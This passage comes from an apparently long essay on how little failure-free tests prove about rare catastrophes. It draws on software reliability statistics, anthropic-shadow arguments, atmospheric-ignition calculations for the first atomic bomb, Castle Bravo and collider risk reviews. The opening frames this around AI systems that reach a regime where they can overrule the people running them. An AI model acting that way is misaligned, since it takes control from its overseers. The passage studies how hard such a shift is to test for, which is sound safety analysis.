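Nobody knows at what scale theories of minds break down, and it isn't clear what quantity would measure that scale. AI developers do have power laws that relate a model's average error in predicting text to the computing power used to train it, but these don't predict what a system will do when it is able to overrule the people running it. Soares describes what a mature science might look like. Several teams would be able to hand-write small programs that do parts of what trained systems do, would identify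 strange failures before experiments revealed them, and would have competing models of how AI minds would work at larger scales. Where those models disagreed, researchers would at least have a sign that they should stop relying on any of them.

Size may also be the wrong thing to watch. When Soares's mock dictator Bob takes over the country, his mind stays the same, but he can get away with more. This is more like the chain reaction than the probe, because a small change in circumstances could lead to a very different outcome. A developer could keep a system's size and training the same as in testing and still take it outside the tested domain by giving it access to something new.

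## How much can be inferred from tests without failure

Even inside the tested domain, a record without failures shows only that failures are not common. Suppose each of *n* independent trials has the same chance *p* of failing. Statisticians usually take the highest plausible failure rate to be the value of *p* at which all *n* trials would succeed only 5 per cent of the time.

1. The chance that all *n* trials succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so they set (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.
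2. Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −3.00.
3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

By the rule of three, if 300 parachutes all open, the upper bound on their failure rate at 95 per cent confidence is about 1 per cent, because a higher rate would probably have produced at least one failure. The probability that the true rate is below 1 per cent is not necessarily 95 per cent, because it also depends on what people knew about parachutes beforehand.

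The bound falls only in proportion to the number of trials, so a very low failure rate takes a very large number of trials to demonstrate. Under American aviation guidance, catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems should occur less than once in a billion hours of operation. By the rule of three, showing this takes 3 billion hours without failure, or about 340,000 years. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that the target is not excessive. A system that met it would still have about a 10 per cent chance of failing catastrophically at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems.

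### Why software is hard to certify

For mechanical and electronic parts, engineers can often avoid the long test by measuring how often each part wears out and calculating how often the whole machine will fail. But software doesn't wear out. Its faults are design mistakes that are present from the start, and each has no effect until the program receives an input that triggers it.

Butler and Finelli (1993), working at NASA, examined ways to shorten the test in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Their target was a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight, or about one failure in 10 billion hours. A tester running one copy of the system would wait 1.14 million years on average to see one failure. With 10,000 copies the wait would be 114 years, but such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten.

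Testers might instead extrapolate from debugging, by recording how much less often a program fails after each fix. In one experiment, a program failed on 98 per cent of inputs after the first fix and on 0.08 per cent after the sixth. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to each of the six programs in that experiment and estimated how long testers would need to find the last fault that had to be fixed to meet the target. The estimates ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years, even assuming that the trends continued perfectly.

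Littlewood and Strigini explain why debugging slows down in this way. The faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so the remaining ones cause failures less often, and removing each one helps less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and finding that out by testing requires another long run of the program.

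A third approach is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and use the output that most versions agree on. If each of three versions fails once in a million runs, and they fail independently, two will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether versions fail independently by running 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason is that some inputs are difficult for everybody, so different teams are likely to make mistakes on the same inputs.

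Butler and Finelli show how easily testers could miss that versions do not fail independently. Suppose each of three versions fails once in 100,000 hours. If failures were independent, two versions would fail together about three times in 10 billion hours. If two actually fail together once in 10 million hours, a test lasting 100 years would still have about a 92 per cent chance of showing no joint failure, and the testers might conclude that the system was more than 300 times safer than it is. Experiments can reveal that failures are not independent when they are fairly common, but cannot confirm that independence still holds when failures are extremely rare.

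Systems that act seldom and can be tested quickly are an exception. If a system receives one input a day and testers can try ten a second, Butler and Finelli calculate that the million-year test takes 1.3 years. Computers have since made this approach more useful. In a retrospective newsletter article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini accept that engineers can now simulate enormous numbers of tests, though this leaves doubt about the simulator and the program that decides whether each answer was correct. They also deny having set a universal limit on what engineers can demonstrate, since the limit depends on the system and the evidence available. Requirements had meanwhile become stricter. The protection system of a proposed British reactor was to fail no more than once in a billion demands, compared with once in 10 million for an earlier reactor,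 Sizewell B.

### What people believe before the test

The 1993 paper by Littlewood and Strigini also approaches the problem with Bayesian statistics, in which people assign probabilities to the possible failure rates before a test and revise them afterwards. The first set of probabilities is called the prior. For someone who starts with no idea of the failure rate and then sees *t*₀ hours without failure, they derive a simple formula for the chance of getting through a further *t* hours:

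*t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*)

After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, the chance that a system will run for another 1,000 hours without one is 50 per cent, and the chance that it will run for another million is about 0.1 per cent. Even a billion hours without failure give only even odds of a further billion. An observer who can test for only 1,000 hours can conclude that the system has even odds of reaching a million only if they believed in roughly those odds before the test began.

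Some complex products are extremely reliable. The telephone switches of the American company Bell reportedly met a target of three minutes out of service a year for a long time, but engineers knew this from the record of many copies in use. A developer's good record with earlier products gives only limited confidence in a new one. If a method has succeeded on all *n* projects so far, and nobody had any prior reason to trust it, the chance that it succeeds on the next is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes this is 92 per cent, assuming that the new project resembles the earlier ones.

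Detailed priors are hard to justify, but conservative Bayesian inference lets an assessor use a prior without specifying it fully. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) describe an assessor who states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, such as a 90 per cent chance that the failure rate is below some value. Many priors are consistent with these beliefs. The assessor finds the one that gives the software the lowest chance of running without failure in future, and judges the software by that chance.

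Suppose an assessor thinks, before testing, that a program has a 50 per cent chance of having no faults, but assumes nothing about how often it would fail if it had any. The program then completes 1,000 runs without failure. Under the worst prior consistent with the assessor's belief, it has an 83 per cent chance of completing another 1,000, compared with 50 per cent for someone who starts with no idea of the failure rate. But its chance of completing another 100,000 is only 52 per cent, because the worst prior assumes that a faulty program fails rarely enough to survive the test but often enough to fail later. That is hardly more than the assessor's original confidence that the program had no faults.

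The method makes worst-case assumptions only about what the assessor leaves unspecified. Salako and Muhammad's calculation treats successive runs as independent, with the same chance of failure each time. They note earlier results in which small departures from these assumptions greatly changed the answer. An assessor who assumes the worst about the failure rate can therefore still be too optimistic if the assumptions about the runs are wrong.

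### Questions too expensive to answer

The same problem arises outside software. In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), the nuclear physicist Alvin Weinberg proposed the term "trans-science" for questions of fact that science cannot answer. One of his examples was the effect of low doses of radiation. Experiments at high doses had shown that 30 roentgens of X-rays double the natural mutation rate in mice. If the effect is proportional to the dose, 150 millirems, which was close to the yearly limit for the public at the time, should raise the rate by half a per cent. Weinberg reports that a direct experiment would need about 8 billion mice to establish this at 95 per cent confidence, and 195 million at 60 per cent.

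The numbers are so large because the mutation rates in two groups of mice differ by chance, and that difference shrinks only with the square root of the number of animals, so detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many mice. Raising the dose about thirtyfold reduces the requirement to about 10 million mice, which is still impractical, and biologists would then have to work out what the result meant for the lower dose. Some indirect evidence suggested that low doses did less harm than they would if harm were proportional to dose, but it too relied on extrapolation from high doses.

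Weinberg's other example was a catastrophic reactor accident. Engineers estimated its probability by listing the sequences of component failures that could cause it and multiplying the components' failure rates. The result was around one in 10 million per reactor per year. Checking this directly would mean running about 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years. Even without an accident, the rule of three would show only that the rate was below three in 10 million. Weinberg also distrusted the calculation because nobody could prove the engineers had thought of every way a reactor might fail.

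He thought scientists should first settle whatever research can settle. For the remaining questions, he thought the best method was formal hearings in which opponents of a project can cross-examine its supporters. He did not conclude that society should leave such decisions to experts or give up making them.

### When the tests differ from the real attempt

All these bounds apply to further trials of the same kind. Littlewood and Strigini warn that people can predict a program's reliability from tests only if the test inputs are statistically like those the program will receive in use. They add that engineers couldn't correct for a difference because they had no way to measure how demanding one software environment is compared with another. For the first action in a new regime, there are no relevant trials unless there is a reason to think the old ones count.

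*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) mentions an example from the programming language Java, whose standard library included a widely used textbook routine for searching sorted lists. After nine years, someone found a fault in the routine that appears only when the list is very large. Millions of successful searches of shorter lists gave no information about this fault, because the faulty step works correctly on short lists.

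Suppose engineers have tested a device 3,000 times without failure and now want to use it at a larger scale. If it works in the same way at that scale, its chance of failure is at most about 0.1 per cent by the rule of three. But suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a new mechanism takes over at the larger scale, and that the device would then have a 50 per cent chance of failing.

- If the mechanism stays the same, it contributes 0.95 × 0.1 per cent, or about 0.1 per cent.
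- If the mechanism changes, it contributes 0.05 × 50 per cent, or 2.5 per cent.

The total is about 2.6 per cent, and 96 per cent of that comes from the untested possibility that the mechanism changes. A thousand times as many tests at the old scale would reduce the total only to 2.5 per cent. The engineers would do better to investigate whether the mechanism changes, or what happens if it does.

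The answer depends heavily on the 50 per cent, which the tests cannot supply:

| Chance of failure if the mechanism changes | Total chance of failure |
|---|---|
| 100% | 5.1% |
| 50% | 2.6% |
| 10% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 0.15% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% |

Littlewood and Strigini suggest that a cautious assessor can always use the top row, treating the system as certain to fail whenever an assumption behind the analysis is false. This gives a safe upper limit, but in many cases the limit is far too high, because a false assumption often does no harm.

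### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

Ord and colleagues apply the same arithmetic to arguments. Suppose a report concludes that the chance of a catastrophe is one in a billion. The figure is correct only if the report's reasoning is sound. Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A that the argument is sound. The probability of the catastrophe is then

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

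where P(X|A) means the probability of X given that A is true. The report supplies only P(X|A). If readers think there is one chance in a thousand that the argument is flawed, and one in a thousand that the catastrophe would happen if it were, P(X) comes to just over one in a million. This is a thousand times the report's estimate. The correction is negligible for ordinary risks, where it might turn 10 per cent into 10.001 per cent. It dominates when the stated probability is extremely small, which is when readers are most likely to feel reassured.

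Ord and colleagues found no reliable statistics on how often risk assessments are flawed, so they gathered indirect evidence. Journals had retracted about 6 in 100,000 papers in a large medical database, and a statistical model estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 per cent of the statistical results contained errors. Hospital staff, who have every reason to be careful, got drug doses wrong about 1 to 2 per cent of the time.

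None of these figures measures P(not A) for a safety report. Medical papers may be less reliable than calculations in physics, and most of the errors in the journal sample came from rounding or copying, which need not change a conclusion. On the other hand, many serious flaws never lead to a retraction. Still, the evidence shows that nobody should put the chance of a flaw in a complicated argument at one in a billion. If a calculation has 30 steps, as one safety analysis for an American particle collider did, an error rate of 1 in 10,000 per step gives a 0.3 per cent chance of at least one mistake.

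Errors can lie in the theory, in the model that applies it to a case, or in the calculation. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin estimated from the Earth's temperature and the rate at which rock conducts heat that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. He did not know about radioactivity, which heats the Earth from within, and checking his arithmetic could not have revealed it. The designers of Castle Bravo had the necessary nuclear theory but left an important reaction out of their model. Independent recalculation is good at catching mistakes in calculation, but it is less likely to reveal a gap in the theory if everyone who checks the work has learned the same theory, much as separate programming teams failed on the same inputs.

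A second argument for safety helps if it relies on different assumptions. If two independent arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. Ord and colleagues give this answer to the objection that the problem is hopeless because no argument is certain.

P(X|not A) is harder to estimate, and Ord and colleagues admit that for exotic physics people have very little idea what value to give it. A critic can inflate it by professing ignorance and calling the chances even. But a flaw in an argument for safety is not evidence of danger. A bridge usually stands even if someone made an arithmetical error in proving that it would. P(X|not A) should be the probability a reasonable person would give the catastrophe after learning that this argument had failed, using everything else they know. That could be high for a device that depends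 on a delicate balance of forces and extremely low for an event with no known way of causing harm.

Ord and colleagues consider the objection that their method would forbid even dropping a pencil, since nobody can be certain that this is harmless. They reply that without any plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel. They also apply the method to their own paper. Even if there is a 90 per cent chance that readers should take the report's estimate of one in a billion at face value, and only a 10 per cent chance that they should use one in a million instead, the combined estimate is about one in 10 million, a hundred times the report's figure.

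The same difficulty arises when disputes about science reach the courts. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) cites a physicist who spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that black holes made at the Large Hadron Collider would cause a disaster. Such a number can follow from a theory, but nobody could be that confident in the theory itself. A judge therefore has to ask how likely the estimate is to be wrong, which the number doesn't measure.

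*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends the use of such rough probabilities against people who object to using them at all. It compares the risk from AI with the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, and points out that the engineers who warned against that launch had no large statistical trials either. People who manage risks regularly work with imprecise and disputed expert estimates, and have to, because doing nothing is also a choice. This justifies using a rough estimate of P(X|not A), but the estimate is still rough. Where plausible values lead to opposite decisions, as they might in the table above, the calculation is useful for showing which quantity people need to investigate.

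### What our own survival can tell us

Life on Earth has lasted nearly 4 billion years, a safety record much longer than any test. This does not show that natural events capable of ending all life are extremely rare, because people could not have found such an extinction in their own past, however common such extinctions are. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that estimates based on past frequencies therefore systematically understate the risk of events that destroy observers.

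A simple model in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) shows the effect. If 1,000 planets with life each have a 50 per cent chance of suffering a great catastrophe, and life survives one catastrophe in ten, about 500 planets escape and about 50 of the 500 that are hit still have life. That leaves 550 planets where anyone could later study the geological record, and only 9 per cent of them show a past catastrophe. The true chance was 50 per cent, or 5.5 times as high. The paper calls this ratio the anthropic overconfidence parameter and describes inferences from the past as unreliable when it exceeds 1. The ratio is larger for deadlier catastrophes.

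Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, looked for evidence free of this bias. They considered events such as the Earth collapsing into a black hole, which some people feared particle colliders might cause. Astronomers can tell that no other planet from Mercury to Neptune has collapsed into a black hole, and this evidence avoids the bias because humans could have evolved even if one had. The same approach does not work for vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space. It would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path, so nobody could see it happen elsewhere and survive to report it.

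For vacuum decay, Tegmark and Bostrom used the date at which the Earth formed, 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If such events strike a region of space once every τ years on average, the chance that the region survives for a time *t* is e^(−*t*/τ). When τ is short, nearly all observers should live on planets that formed early, because few regions last long enough for later ones to form. If τ were 1 billion years, for example, a region would be about 55 times less likely to survive until a given date than until a date 4 billion years earlier. Tegmark and Bostrom compared the Earth's formation date with an estimate of when habitable planets formed across cosmic history, and ruled out values of τ below 2.5 billion years at 95 per cent confidence and below 1.1 billion at 99.9 per cent.

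They conclude that natural events of this kind sterilise a planet like ours at most about once in a billion years. Using a figure of at least 1,000 natural collisions for every similar one in an accelerator, they put the yearly risk from accelerators at no more than one in a trillion.

In *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, the physicist Adrian Kent objected that the Earth's formation date is evidence only about catastrophes that can also ruin a region before its planets form. An asteroid cannot destroy a planet that does not yet exist, so frequent asteroid strikes would not make observers more likely to live on early planets. In the extended version of their paper, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent for finding loopholes. They use the formation date for vacuum decay and rely on other evidence for most of the other dangers. Kent also questioned the factor of 1,000, which falls to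 10 on the most cautious assumptions about the physics. The yearly limit for accelerators would then be one in 10 billion.

More recent critics doubt that there was a bias to avoid. In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Thomas (2024) accepts that we could not have observed our own extinction but argues that our survival is still evidence. He compares two ways of studying a Mediterranean diet. A researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on the diet learns little from the fact that none has died of a heart attack, since this is true of any living centenarian. A researcher who picks ten young people on the diet at random and later finds that all of them lived to 100 learns a good deal.

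In Thomas's main example, each generation in a series faces the same unknown chance of a supervolcanic eruption, and each eruption has a known chance of ending life. Suppose an eruption is fatal half the time, and people find that one occurred in the past 100 generations. They want to compare an eruption rate of 1 per cent per generation with a rate of 10 per cent.

1. One eruption in 100 generations has a 37 per cent chance of occurring at the lower rate and a 0.03 per cent chance at the higher. This favours the lower rate by about 1,250 to 1.
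2. The one eruption then had to be non-fatal. The chance of that is 50 per cent at either rate, so it leaves the comparison unchanged.
3. Someone who takes survival for granted, and asks only what survivors would see, divides each result by the chance of surviving 100 generations. That chance is 61 per cent at the lower rate and 0.6 per cent at the higher, and the evidence for the lower rate shrinks to about 12 to 1.

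The third step produces the anthropic shadow. Thomas thinks it leaves out the fact that life was much more likely to last this long at the lower rate. Once that is included, the two effects cancel, and the frequency of catastrophes in the geological record is a good guide to their true frequency. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* is right that inhabited planets have had fewer catastrophes than other planets, but its model takes the risk as given and does not cover what someone who doesn't know the risk should infer from being alive.

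The disagreement is over whether people may treat their own existence as evidence in this way. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, a forum post, finds that the original argument works only with two unstated assumptions, that there are very many planets with observers and that people must reason as if they were drawn at random from one particular class of observers. The post describes the second as much harder to defend, and notes that Bostrom himself has advised against trusting conclusions that change with the choice of class. Thomas's calculation seems better for someone who counts all the available evidence, though it relies on a view about probability and existence that philosophers still dispute.

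Both sides are discussing hazards that have threatened the Earth throughout its history. Tegmark and Bostrom say their limit does not generally cover disasters that become possible only with new technology, such as nuclear war or engineered microbes. It covers accelerators only because similar collisions have always occurred in nature.

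## Physics calculations that had to be right before the experiment

Nobody had set off an atomic bomb before July 1945, so the physicists who built the first one had to calculate beforehand that it would not burn up the atmosphere. The designers of hydrogen bombs and particle colliders later faced similar questions.

### The fear of igniting the air

In the summer of 1942, about eight physicists met at Berkeley, California, to discuss bomb design. One of them, Edward Teller, asked what an atomic explosion would do to the air. Most of the air is nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei release energy when they fuse. If the explosion made some nitrogen fuse, and this heated the surrounding air enough for more to fuse, the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere.

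J. Robert Oppenheimer, who soon became head of the Los Alamos laboratory, took a train to consult his superior, Arthur Compton. The two men talked at Compton's holiday home in Michigan and, as Compton remembered it, concluded that they needed experiments to rule the danger out (Wiescher and Langanke, *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, 2024). Meanwhile, Hans Bethe estimated how often nitrogen nuclei would get close enough to fuse. He found it "incredibly unlikely", he says in a 1991 interview that Horgan prints in full in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Bethe also recalls that in 1942 the group thought an atomic bomb might easily ignite liquid deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and later found that this was very difficult. The group was therefore wrong about one fusion reaction in the same summer that it was right about another, but the mistake was harmless because it only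 made them too hopeful about a weapon.

During the war, Emil Konopinski worked at Los Alamos on whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere. He, Teller and Cloyd Marvin set out the argument in a secret report of August 1946, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*. For the burning to spread, each newly heated region of air must gain energy from fusion faster than it loses it. The three men compared the two rates, and wherever they were unsure, they chose the assumption that made ignition more likely.

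1. They took every fusion to release 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), the yield of the most energetic reaction they thought likely.
2. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. They assumed that each nucleus presents a target of 2 barns (a barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres), about its full geometric size. In the more pessimistic of two versions, they ignored the electrical repulsion that keeps slow nuclei apart. In the related reactions that people had measured, in which neutrons or helium nuclei strike nitrogen, the target was about an eighth of a barn at most.
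3. On the other side of the balance, hot nuclei pass energy to electrons, and the electrons give off X-rays as they swerve past nuclei. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so the energy escapes.
4. They divided the rate of loss by the rate of gain and called the result the safety factor. The burning cannot spread while this is above 1.

The safety factor falls as the air gets hotter. Wiescher's *The Manhattan Project and the Development of Nuclear Astrophysics* quotes a passage from the report that calls this disquieting and puts the factor at only about 1.6 just beyond a temperature of 10 MeV. That temperature is about 116 billion degrees, more than 7,000 times as hot as the centre of the Sun.

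A margin of 1.6 is thin, and the report did not rely on it alone. A small pocket of hot air would not start the burning, because the fast nuclei would escape before sharing their energy. The report put the necessary volume at more than 1,000 cubic metres. Bringing the nuclei in that much air to 10 MeV takes roughly 30 megatons (the energy of 30 million tons of TNT), or 1,500 times the energy of the first bomb, even if none is wasted. Hydrogen bombs did eventually release that much, and the report warned that a bomb burning deuterium would lose less of its energy as radiation than a fission bomb does. But a large fireball also loses energy in another way. X-rays inside it collide with hot electrons before escaping and, on average, take energy from them. This loss grows with the size of the fireball, and the report concluded that it would make a chain reaction in air impossible.

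Konopinski, Marvin and Teller still allowed a distant possibility that the air might burn in some less simple way. They also noted that even a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might spread radioactive contamination around the world. They called further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and no satisfactory experiments supported it.

This was more than a year after the first test, and the evidence had been weaker before the test. In October 1945, Teller wrote to Enrico Fermi that the first test had carried more risk because the physicists were then extrapolating further from known facts. According to Wiescher, wartime experiments at the University of Notre Dame confirmed Compton's estimate of the energy lost to radiation. Physicists had only theory for the energy gained from fusion until a cyclotron at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, came into operation in 1952.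 Wiescher and Langanke report that nitrogen nuclei proved less likely to fuse than the 1946 report had assumed. They add that a bomb heats the air only to a few million degrees, at which nuclei rarely overcome their repulsion.

### Exaggerated assumptions and missing mechanisms

Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate known for his work on high pressures, raised a different kind of objection before the underwater bomb tests of 1946. He wrote to Bethe that even the best human intellect lacks the imagination to foresee what might happen far inside new territory. Bridgman admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, but his objection did not require it. Exaggerating a reaction rate protects against measurement error but not against a reaction that nobody has considered. In the same month, Bethe (1946) told the public that concern about chain reactions in air and water was "very well taken" and needed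 detailed examination.

The best answer to whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the air or the sea came thirty years later. In 1975 H. C. Dudley, a professor of radiation physics, warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that it might. The American government asked the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, to look again, and its director replied in a letter, *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* (Batzel, 1975). The laboratory's computer model started with a 375-megaton explosion. It set the cross-section for nitrogen fusion, the effective target size for the reaction, at five times the geometric size at high energies, and at 1 barn at low energies, where the true value is almost zero. It set every other reaction rate at 10 to 1,000 times its measured value. Even so, the burning stopped after adding less than 2.5 per cent to the energy of the explosion. For the sea, the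 laboratory assumed a 500-megaton explosion and more than 100 times the real amount of deuterium, and the burning added 0.006 per cent. The burning failed to spread even through a sea of pure heavy water.

Two of Batzel's other arguments partly answer Bridgman, because they depend less on having listed every reaction. One is an energy budget. If all the nitrogen in a volume of air burned, and the energy reached equilibrium between matter and radiation, radiation would hold more than 99 per cent of it and the temperature would stay below about 17 million degrees. The other is that some stars have kept the same ingredients hot for billions of years. If nitrogen burned far more readily than theory predicts, the effect would be visible in those stars.

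In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, also at Livermore, calculated what it would take to set off a fusion explosion in the oceans. They found that the oceans would need twenty times as much deuterium as they have, and a bomb of 20 million megatons. The largest bomb ever exploded, the Soviet Tsar Bomba of 1961, released 50 megatons. The real safety margin is therefore far larger than 1.6. That figure rested on pessimistic assumptions, and physicists could measure the real margin only after they had replaced those assumptions with data.

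### Three in a million

The three-in-a-million chance of destroying the world that people often attribute to the physicists comes from an article that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959 after talking to Compton. In her account, the figure was primarily a limit on acceptable risk. According to the passage quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance had been more than about three in a million, and the calculated chance was "slightly less". Dudley repeated the figure in 1975, but a note to Horgan's interview gives it as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

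Bethe replied to Dudley that no such probability had ever existed. "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible," he wrote, and said Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. In the 1991 interview, he added that Compton had never seen Bethe's calculations or Konopinski's better ones.

The 1946 method could not have produced a probability like Buck's three in a million, because a safety factor is a ratio of two energy rates. Turning it into a probability would require judging how likely the physicists were to have the rates wrong or to have missed something. Bethe was talking about whether the air can burn, which has a definite answer, and not about the chance that the calculation was mistaken. In 1942 that chance was not zero, since the group had just misjudged deuterium, but nobody had grounds for putting it at three in a million.

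### Castle Bravo

In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. The yield was 15 megatons. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* puts the predicted yield at 6 to 7 megatons, while *Castle Bravo revisited*, by the historian Wellerstein (2013), puts the highest prediction at 6.

Ivy Mike, in November 1952, was the first full-scale American test of a thermonuclear bomb, although *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) says it was Bravo. Mike burned liquid deuterium, which needed a refrigeration plant too bulky for any aircraft. Bravo was the first American test of a thermonuclear bomb with solid fuel, a compound of lithium and deuterium, and it showed that such a weapon could be made small enough to deliver.

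A bomb of this kind gets much of its fusion energy from deuterium combining with tritium, a still heavier form of hydrogen. It makes the tritium during the explosion, when neutrons strike the lithium. Natural lithium is a mixture of two isotopes, and both can supply tritium:

- lithium-6 + neutron → helium + tritium, which releases 4.8 MeV
- lithium-7 + fast neutron → helium + tritium + slower neutron, which absorbs 2.5 MeV

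Neutrons below about 3 MeV produce tritium only from lithium-6. But deuterium-tritium fusion releases 14 MeV neutrons, and at that energy lithium-7 yields about ten times as much tritium as lithium-6. The lithium-7 reaction also releases a slower neutron, which can produce more tritium by striking a lithium-6 nucleus.

About 40 per cent of the lithium in Bravo was lithium-6 and the rest was lithium-7. According to the usual account, the designers treated the lithium-7 as inert, but it more than doubled the yield. Nielsen gives this account, as does *The Black Hole Case* (2009), an article on the lawsuits against the Large Hadron Collider that takes the example from Ord and colleagues. The article adds that a later test in the series, Castle Romeo, gave 11 megatons, three times its predicted yield, and attributes the excess to the same assumption.

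Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, call this explanation false. Both work at Los Alamos, which designed the bomb. They confirm that the laboratory knew little about lithium-7 in early 1954. A paper published on the day of the test estimated the cross section, or likelihood, of one tritium-producing reaction at 50 thousandths of a barn. By July a colleague had raised the estimate to 325, mostly by reanalysing existing measurements, and the modern value is 302. But when Los Alamos physicists recently recalculated the explosion with modern computer codes, lithium-7 contributed little to it. Livermore checked this independently at their request and got similar results. Bates and Chadwick suspect another weakness in the original calculations, perhaps in the treatment of materials under extreme pressure, and they think the real reason may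 never be fully known.

The calculation is in an internal laboratory report, so outsiders have to take the result largely on trust. Even so, results from two laboratories using separate codes are better evidence than a story that people at Los Alamos repeated for decades without, it seems, recalculating the explosion. The designers did have a gap in their knowledge of lithium-7, and when they found it after the test, it was easy to assume that it had caused the error. They corrected their lithium data within months, but seventy years later nobody can say for certain why the prediction was wrong. If Bates and Chadwick are right, Bravo is a better example of how hard it can be to learn the cause of a failure that everyone saw than of a disaster caused by one omitted reaction.

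### The fallout from Bravo

The Castle Bravo test did most of its harm through fallout. In an official history, *Castle Bravo Fifty Years of Legend and Lore*, Kunkle and Ristvet (2013) count about 665 islanders who received too much radiation. The authorities had to evacuate three atolls. Fallout also reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died.

A larger explosion makes more fallout, but Wellerstein lists other causes unrelated to the mistaken prediction. Ten of the 15 megatons came from fission, which creates most of the radioactive debris. The bomb stood on a coral reef, and its fireball engulfed the ground. Coral shatters into grains heavy enough to fall back within hours, before they lose much of their radioactivity. The Tsar Bomba was more than three times as powerful but left only about a seventh as much fission debris because nearly all its energy came from fusion.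 Its fireball also never touched the ground.

The planners could have known this, because Ivy Mike had also been a large fission-heavy explosion on a coral reef. Wellerstein explains that Mike's fallout blew over the open sea, while the only monitoring seems to have been on islands. Many planners came to believe that Mike had produced very little fallout. Mike was a precursor in the strict sense, but they drew the wrong lesson from it because their instruments were in the wrong place. A successful test can leave people worse informed than no test if they treat missing measurements as evidence that no harm occurred.

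The weapons programme carried on with the rest of the series after Bravo, so the test was not a critical try for the programme or for humanity. But for the people of Rongelap, one of the evacuated atolls, much of the damage was permanent. Los Alamos credits the public outcry with contributing to the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space.

Nielsen says he is glad physicists got the lithium calculation wrong and the nitrogen calculation right. To predict Bravo's yield, the designers had to estimate every large effect fairly accurately. Konopinski and his colleagues only had to show that one quantity was always smaller than another, and they could use a more pessimistic value than their best guess for every uncertain number. Bravo's yield was about two and a half times the prediction. If the inputs to the 1946 balance had been best guesses, an error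 of that size would have wiped out a safety factor of 1.6. An upper limit is usually easier to get right than a prediction, and Bravo's safety arrangements relied on predictions of both the yield and the fallout.

### Collisions that had already happened in nature

Particle physicists had a kind of evidence that the bomb designers lacked. In 1999 the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory was about to start colliding gold nuclei. After alarm in the press, the laboratory asked Robert Jaffe, Wit Busza, Jack Sandweiss and Frank Wilczek to review three imagined disasters. The collisions might create a black hole that swallowed the Earth, trigger the decay of empty space, or produce a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter containing strange quarks as well as the up and down quarks of ordinary nuclei. A stable, negatively charged strangelet could attract ordinary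 nuclei and convert them into more strange matter, growing until it had consumed the planet.

The review gave theoretical reasons to dismiss each idea. In most calculations, strangelets are positively charged, so they would repel nuclei, and a collision hot enough to create strange quarks would tend to break up any lump they formed. The review also cited the violent collisions that cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been producing for billions of years.

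A cosmic ray needs far more energy than a collider beam to make the same new particles. In a collider, two beams meet head on, and nearly all their energy can go into making new particles. A cosmic ray hits something at rest, and most of its energy goes into carrying the debris forward. To match a head-on collision of two protons with total energy *E*, a cosmic-ray proton needs about *E*²/2*m*, where *m* is the energy equivalent of a proton's mass, 0.938 GeV. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva was designed to reach 14,000 GeV, which a cosmic ray would need about 100 million GeV to match. Physicists have detected cosmic rays with more than a thousand times that energy. In 2008 a safety group at CERN, the laboratory that runs the LHC, estimated that more than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays above the matching energy had struck the Earth since it formed, about 100,000 times the number of collisions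 the LHC was expected to produce.

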